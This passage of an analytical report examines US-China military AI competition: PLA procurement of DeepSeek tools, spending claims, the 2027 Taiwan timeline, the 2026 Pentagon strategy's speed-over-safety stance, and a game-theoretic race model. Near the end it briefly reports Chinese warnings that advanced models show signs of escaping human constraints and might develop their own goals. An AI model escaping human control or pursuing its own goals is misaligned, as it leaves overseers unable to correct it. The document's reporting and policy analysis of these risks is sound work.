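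Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, found evidence that the PLA was awarding contracts for AI tools as well as requesting them. Over six months in 2025, the PLA issued dozens of procurement documents seeking tools built on DeepSeek's models, and private companies won most of the contracts. One supplier, Shanxi 100 Trust, appeared to have defense contracts for AI hardware worth tens of millions of renminbi (several million dollars). Its machines run mainly on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Still, the PLA's procurement site posts around 25,000 notices a day, so the DeepSeek notices are a very small part of its purchasing.

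Cheung and Lau describe trials and disagreement inside the Chinese defense establishment. A senior aircraft designer said his team was already using DeepSeek in its research. Other specialists reported that a smaller version of the model sometimes gave dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively, and that some favorable results came from tests too small to justify confidence in them. Cheung and Lau conclude that adoption "remains nascent."

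The evidence had grown by November 2026, when the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee published a joint report on Chinese AI models, with an annex on the AI company Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force. *ChinaTechNews* published a short edited version of a news agency's story about the report, *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). According to the summary, people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August, though what they discussed is unknown. The PLA had also sought servers that could run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. The headline and first sentence state that the PLA is using such models in cyber exercises, but the procurement records in the summary are about what it wanted to buy.

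A contract shows that a unit ordered something, but not that the company delivered it or that soldiers can use it under attack. Judging either would take results from exercises or combat, or records from the units themselves, and none of these studies has them.

### Does China spend more on military AI and adopt it faster?

At the 2023 House hearing that AFCEA covered, Alexandr Wang said that China was on track to spend about three times as much on AI as the US government. He gave the figures behind this claim in a written statement that Senator Chuck Schumer's office published. He put Chinese government spending in 2023 at $14.75 billion and the Biden administration's request for the following fiscal year at $5.5 billion, a ratio of about 2.7. His footnote for these figures links only to a law firm's page on the US budget, so the source of the Chinese figure is unclear.

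Even if the figure is right, it covers AI spending by the whole government, so it does not show how much the PLA receives. It also leaves out the much larger sums that American companies invest.

In a separate claim, reported by Defense One (2023), Wang told lawmakers that the PLA devoted 1 to 2 percent of its budget to AI, while the Pentagon devoted 0.1 to 0.2 percent. The PLA's share is ten times the Pentagon's, but the Pentagon has a much larger budget, so the ratio of actual spending would be much smaller. If the American budget were three times the size of China's, for example, the PLA would be spending a little over three times as much on AI as the Pentagon. Both claims are Wang's estimates, and no independent check of either is available.

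Wang's claim about data has more support. NewsNation's *US must play to strengths over China in military AI* quotes him as telling the same hearing that the Pentagon produces far more data than the PLA. The experts whose work Bresnick and the RAND researchers read agree that the PLA has trouble collecting and using military data. But they did not compare the PLA's data with the Pentagon's, and Wang himself thought the Pentagon wasted most of its data.

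China has much more data of other kinds. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, counts "extensive datasets" among China's strengths in AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The People's Republic of Data* (2026) describes how Beijing declared data a factor of production in 2020 and is marshaling it for intelligence and military purposes as well as economic growth. Civilian data can help the PLA predict political events or aim propaganda at particular people. It is less useful for training a weapon to recognize a camouflaged vehicle, so the PLA could have plenty of data for influence operations but too little for combat.

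It is harder to say whether the PLA is adopting AI faster than the US military. The strongest public evidence for urgency comes from CSET's procurement study, which shows that PLA units want ways to find the ships, submarines and satellites that the United States would depend on in a Pacific war, and want results within months. Probasco and colleagues themselves conclude that American leaders should reform purchasing and allow faster experiments. But deadlines of three to six months for small prototypes are weak evidence of how long the PLA takes to equip and train a whole force, and the researchers did not compare them with deadlines for similar American projects.

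The strongest evidence that speakers have overstated the danger comes from China. Many of the experts in Bresnick's study thought that the United States was ahead in fielding AI as well as inventing it, although their articles are now at least four years old. Bresnick considers it difficult to establish where either military stands, "let alone conduct a direct comparison." The public evidence therefore does not support a claim that the PLA is adopting AI faster than the U.S. military, or a confident claim that it is adopting AI more slowly.

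American officials describe China as a strong competitor in AI that has not overtaken the United States. In its March 2026 annual threat assessment, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026) called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and warned that China aims to lead the world by 2030, but said the United States leads in AI innovation. The office also wrote that China is driving AI adoption "at scale," but that passage is about adoption in general, at home and abroad, and does not mention the PLA.

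The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, Chinese developers are partly following American ones, but the United States may find it hard to keep a lead for long.

### Is China expected to invade Taiwan in 2027?

In its 2026 editorial calendar, AFCEA introduced one theme by saying that China was "expected to invade Taiwan in 2027." But in its March assessment, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence judged that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline for unification. The office judged that the PLA was probably making "steady but uneven progress" on the forces it would need. It also said that Chinese officials recognized that a landing would carry a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervened.

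AFCEA probably wrote its calendar before the assessment came out, and others read the date the same way. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) points out that the assessment contradicts a widespread interpretation of former CIA director William Burns's remarks about 2027.

The best official support for worrying about that year is a Pentagon report from December 2025, which concluded that Beijing expects its forces to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027 (The Washington Times, 2025). This is compatible with the intelligence agencies' judgment, which was about China's plans rather than its readiness. Fox News called the March finding a shift from earlier warnings in Washington, but it described those warnings as being about capability too.

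The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the intelligence agencies understated both cyber risks and China's strategy toward Taiwan. Taiwan is at risk even if an invasion is unlikely, and the agencies themselves expected Beijing to keep pursuing unification by means short of war while the PLA kept preparing to use force if ordered.

By October 2026 some current and former American officials thought a Chinese attack on Taiwan before 2028 was increasingly unlikely, according to *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. They spoke anonymously, so readers cannot judge how widely the government shares their view. One reason they gave was Xi's anti-corruption campaign, which has left only two active members, including Xi, on the seven-seat commission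 that runs the armed forces. Another was that Beijing wants to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election. One official said that "way too many pieces" were still missing for what would be the hardest military operation since the Normandy landings.

None of the reasons in the report concerned AI. The officials thought Beijing might increasingly consider force from 2028 if the Democratic Progressive Party, which champions Taiwan's separate identity, wins a fourth term in a row. That would make the years after 2027 more dangerous for the US military than 2027.

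## How was speed of adoption weighed against safety?

In its strongest form, the argument for adopting military AI quickly is about learning. Soldiers find out what an AI system is good for by using it, and developers improve it in response. A military that starts early goes through this cycle more often, and a rival that starts late may not catch up before a war begins. If China will field such systems whatever the United States does, American caution only gives the PLA more time to learn. On these premises, delay is worse than error, because commanders can withdraw or repair a faulty system but a country cannot undo a lost war. The argument does not depend on China being ahead or invading Taiwan in 2027.

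The Foreign Policy Research Institute supported this view. It argued that the Pentagon has more trouble adopting technology than inventing it, while China is good at buying commercial techniques for the PLA and spreading them through the force. It cited a CSET study of 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and defense research institutes led that market, but newer suppliers were also entering it. The notices do not show how soon troops use what the PLA buys.

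The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, made the argument official policy in an AI strategy dated January 9. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He did not estimate either risk or define "alignment." AI researchers use the word for how well a system's behavior matches what people intend, but in a memo to senior officials it could also mean agreement among offices. If Hegseth meant the first, he was accepting that some military systems will behave in ways people did not intend.

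### What Signal printed about safety, 2021 to 2025

Signal's most detailed article on the subject was Robert Ackerman's *Federal AI Framework Aims at Accountability, Responsibility* (November 2021). It covered guidelines from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) groups them under governance, data, performance and monitoring. Taka Ariga, GAO's chief data scientist, told Ackerman that AI systems are prone to "drift," in which performance moves away from the original design as the model or the incoming data changes. Agencies therefore have to keep checking a system after they deploy it. Farahnaaz Khakoo-Mausel, an assistant director at GAO, warned that the kinds of people involved may differ between a system's development and its use, which can bias its results. She said that someone must be responsible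 for stopping a model that no longer works, and that ethics is a job for management, not for data scientists.

GAO wrote the guidelines for all federal agencies, and neither official discussed combat. Drift is likely to be worse in combat, because an enemy changes its behavior on purpose.

AFCEA reported that two witnesses at the 2023 House hearing also spoke about testing. Alexandr Wang, the source of most of the article's race language, wanted "proper testing evaluation mechanisms" to ensure that every military use of AI followed the Pentagon's ethical principles. Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at the software company DataRobot, complained that evaluation took too long and said standard procedures would make it much faster. The article used her remark as an example of slow American purchasing.

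Mahmoudian's proposal would save time without removing any checks, so it is more useful than a general call for balance. But officials can only standardize a test once they know what to measure, and the AI commission had found two years earlier that AI needed an entirely new type of testing.

At the 2024 panel in Honolulu, Ed Barnabas of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton said developers should be transparent, accountable and subject to continuous human oversight, and warned against trusting AI blindly. On the same panel, Trey Coleman argued that the side that decides faster will win. These positions conflict in practice, because faster decisions leave a human supervisor less time to notice a mistake. AFCEA reported both views without noting the conflict, and listed both ethics and rapid deployment in the subheading as crucial to military competition.

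AFCEA president Lawrence raised a similar problem in 2025 in *Trusting AI and All War Fighting Technologies*. It began with a 2016 Georgia Tech experiment in which people in a mock fire followed a robot meant to lead them out of the building, even when it malfunctioned. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, said people seemed to think that such machines would never make mistakes.

The people in the experiment trusted the robot too much. Yet Lawrence went on to write as if people did not yet trust AI enough, saying that without cybersecurity, AI programs would never fully gain warfighters' confidence. Cybersecurity protects a machine against attackers, but it would not have helped people following a robot that was faulty for other reasons. Lawrence did not mention testing. The only "arms race" in her column, in a quotation from Forbes, is between hackers and defenders.

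The risks in these four texts are unreliable systems, biased data, hacking and excessive trust. None of the speakers Signal quoted discussed an accidental clash between rival forces, an AI error that escalates a crisis, or a weapon its operators cannot control. Khakoo-Mausel came closest when she talked about stopping a model, but her point was about good management. The commission had written at length about accidents and escalation, and some Chinese military writers worried about escalation and loss of control. Short reports on panels and interviews have little room for these subjects, so Signal may not have chosen to leave them out.

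### The 2026 strategy and Signal's coverage

Hegseth's strategy created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute and send other obstacles to senior officials for a quick decision. His list of "blockers" includes test and evaluation, certification, contracting and the approvals software needs to run on military networks. He wanted the military to be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He also gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services, so suppliers' usage policies would not limit lawful military applications.

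The board may be able to waive Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons in which the AI commission had expressed confidence, because the directive is a department policy and not a statute. Hegseth did not say whether the board could do so.

Hegseth still called for testing, through continuous experiments in the field with feedback from operators "within days not years." Such trials are good for finding faults that troops notice in ordinary use. They are less likely to reveal rare failures, or weaknesses that an enemy would wait until a war to exploit. The strategy requires figures on how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but no count of errors or accidents.

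The strategy does not name China. Hegseth wrote of a "race" and an "AI arms race" against unnamed adversaries, and said the United States was already ahead in integrating AI. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treated barriers such as test and evaluation as "operational risks." The commission had worried more about fielding systems without adequate tests.

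The organizers' summary of a February 2026 AI summit, in U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *USINDOPACOM AI Summit Focuses on Practical Integration* (2026), repeated the message that speed wins. It predicted that the side that develops, deploys and adapts algorithms fastest will decide future conflicts.

*DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future* (2026), Signal's report on a panel at AFCEA's 2026 intelligence summit, was also about speed and scale. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that under Army doctrine a fire support cell, the staff who coordinate artillery and air strikes, can handle 13 or 14 targets a day. By comparison, he put the pace in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, at more than 1,000 targets a day, and the total at 13,000 over 38 days.

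Stanley's numbers are inconsistent. Striking 13,000 targets in 38 days averages about 340 a day, so 1,000 can only have been the pace on the busiest days. He also compared one cell with a whole campaign that may have involved many cells. Even a correct comparison would not show how many of the targets were the right ones. Signal's article does not discuss accuracy, testing, accidents or human oversight. When Stanley called it "absolutely terrifying how far we have to go," he was talking about progress in adopting AI.

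Testing did come up at an AFCEA Hawaii event that August, where it was presented as a service to industry. According to U.S. Pacific Command's *AFCEA Event Highlights Mission-Ready AI and PMTEC's Role in Pacific Warfighting Readiness* (2026), the training official Andre Stridiron invited companies to try out prototypes alongside troops during exercises, because products designed years earlier no longer suited a region where threats change daily. A Marine officer summed up the attitude to risk by quoting a colleague: "Fail forward, but go together." This is sensible advice for an exercise, which is meant to let failures happen where they do little harm, but it is much less suitable for a system that chooses targets in a war.

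### Does testing slow adoption down?

Some officials who wanted the United States to outpace China denied that safety and speed were in conflict. Defense One's *China Is 'Danger Close' to US in AI Race* covered a March 2021 talk to an industry audience by Lieutenant General Michael Groen, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Groen called China's aim of dominating AI by 2030 "danger close," but he rejected the idea that ethical guidelines were holding the military back. He argued that commanders will not use AI they do not trust, and that trust comes from testing that shows a system works where troops will use it and alongside their other equipment. The commission made much the same case that month.

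Mikel Rodriguez of the research organization MITRE gave a technical reason to expect trouble without such tests. Commercial algorithms do well when developers can train them on many examples of everything they must recognize, such as cats and dogs, but a military may need to find a type of launcher when the enemy has only one or two. Rodriguez called this the "Achilles heel" of many AI systems of the time and warned that troops might abandon tools that could have been decisive.

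Groen's argument depends on users being able to tell a reliable system from an unreliable one, or at least holding back until it has been tested. The Georgia Tech experiment, in which people followed a faulty robot through a mock fire, is evidence against this. Some officers will probably rely on a faulty targeting tool too, especially when their superiors are measuring how often they use it. Untested AI might then spread as fast as tested AI, and people would discover its faults later. Testing would still be worthwhile, but more to prevent harm than to speed up adoption.

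The Foreign Policy Research Institute proposed a compromise it called "safe speed." It supported the Barrier Removal Board but wanted every waiver to come with continuous evaluation and records that auditors can check. It also suggested measuring how long the military takes to return to an earlier version of a system after an update goes wrong. That measurement would address part of the argument for speed, which relies on the claim that commanders can correct errors before they do serious harm. The claim is plausible for software that drafts reports but not for systems whose errors could kill civilians or start a battle, yet Hegseth set the same general expectation of speed for both.

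### Why a race can reward less safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show how competition can lead developers to take risks they would otherwise avoid. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c − s* wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at *1 − e*, where *e* is the enmity between them, so when *e* is 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

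In an example with two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both begin with complete safety, so each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point, a gain of about 0.01. It also accepts a 1 percent risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams have reason to cut safety. They stop at *s = µ/(en)*, where *n* is the number of teams. Here *s* is 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. If *e* is 0.5, the first cut gains a team no more than it loses, and both teams keep complete safety.

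Knowledge makes the race more dangerous. For two teams and *µ* = 1, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the model, when both teams' capabilities are known, the leading team takes risks if its rival is close behind. When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks to compensate. Risk falls if skill matters more than risk-taking. When *µ*, which sets how much skill matters relative to risk-taking, is 2 and neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, two teams remain completely safe even at full enmity.

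The model fits military adoption only partly. Its race has a single finish line, whereas the United States and China will field many systems over many years. Its disasters are equally bad for everyone, but a drone that attacks its own side mainly hurts the country that launched it, so that country has more reason to be careful than the teams in the model do. An accident that escalates into war would harm both sides and is closer to what Armstrong and colleagues had in mind. Groen would reject the model's scoring rule, which treats safety purely as a handicap.

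The model and the argument for speed both assume that coming first brings a very large advantage. An official who defends speed on that ground has to accept that the same advantage tempts both sides to neglect safety. A smaller advantage would weaken both the temptation and the case for speed.

The defense analyst Paul Scharre thought "arms race" was the wrong name for the competition. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he cited a definition under which defense spending in an arms race grows by more than 10 percent a year, compared with a historical average of 4 to 5 percent. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said AI made up roughly 1 percent of the US defense budget. At that level, doubling AI spending in a year would raise the total by only about 1 percent. He said the real contest was over which military's culture could absorb the technology.

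Scharre thought the competition could speed up warfare and weaken human control, and that militaries that believed they were in a race might skimp on testing. He had made the point more strongly two years earlier in a Foreign Affairs article, summarized by the Washington think tank CNAS (2019), arguing that the real danger for each country was the rush to deploy unsafe systems, not falling behind. This danger does not depend on spending figures, because officials who believe in the race will hurry whether or not it meets the definition.

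*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security (2025)* argues that a similar process is already under way, in which AI developers replace established safety methods with ill-defined ones to speed up military use. It also argues that large AI models should meet the same risk thresholds as other safety-critical defense systems. Hegseth's decision to list testing among the blockers fits the pattern these critics feared, but it does not prove that the department has fielded less safe systems. Proving that would require records of what the board has waived and what happened afterward.

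### Is it true that China will not show restraint?

The argument for speed also assumes China will press ahead regardless. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes critics who say the story of a US-China race for AI dominance comes almost entirely from the West, often from people who profit from it. Their criticism may be fair for the race to build human-level AI, their main concern, but it is less convincing for military AI. Chinese military authors also expect the faster side to gain the initiative, and the PLA has asked suppliers for prototypes within months.

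Xi Jinping nonetheless agreed with Donald Trump in September 2026 to set up a channel on AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. The commission had called for a similar dialogue in 2021.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters report in AsiaOne, 2026). He said American laboratories still had to keep their lead, but that competition had nothing to do with an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

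Bessent's first description covers every military decision, but his second covers only major operations, which might exclude a strike by a single autonomous drone. "Involved" is also vague, since it applies both to a commander who approves a general plan and to an operator who approves each shot. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. On a loose reading, both militaries could comply without changing anything.

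Chinese officials had been preparing for some of the dangers that worry American researchers, including AI that escapes human control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted that a government safety framework included a warning about AI progress that accelerates itself. But she wrote that Beijing had also dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back.

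Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay on the challenges of governing AI worldwide. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that AI command systems are shortening the time for decisions and that an algorithm's misjudgment could easily escalate a conflict. Qing also warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop its own goals and even threaten human survival. Signal's articles on safety do not mention these risks.

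The essay is weaker evidence of military restraint because Qing Yuan does not discuss the PLA's own weapons or propose any limit on them. Qing Yuan blames unnamed countries' export controls and exclusive alliances for the lack of trust that blocks cooperation on military AI, and calls for long-term dialogue on autonomous weapons but recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health.

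Neither the essay nor Bessent's account includes a commitment by the PLA to delay a system or test one more thoroughly. But both show that Beijing is willing to talk about human control, so American officials could ask for specific commitments before they treat Chinese recklessness as a reason to waive their own tests.
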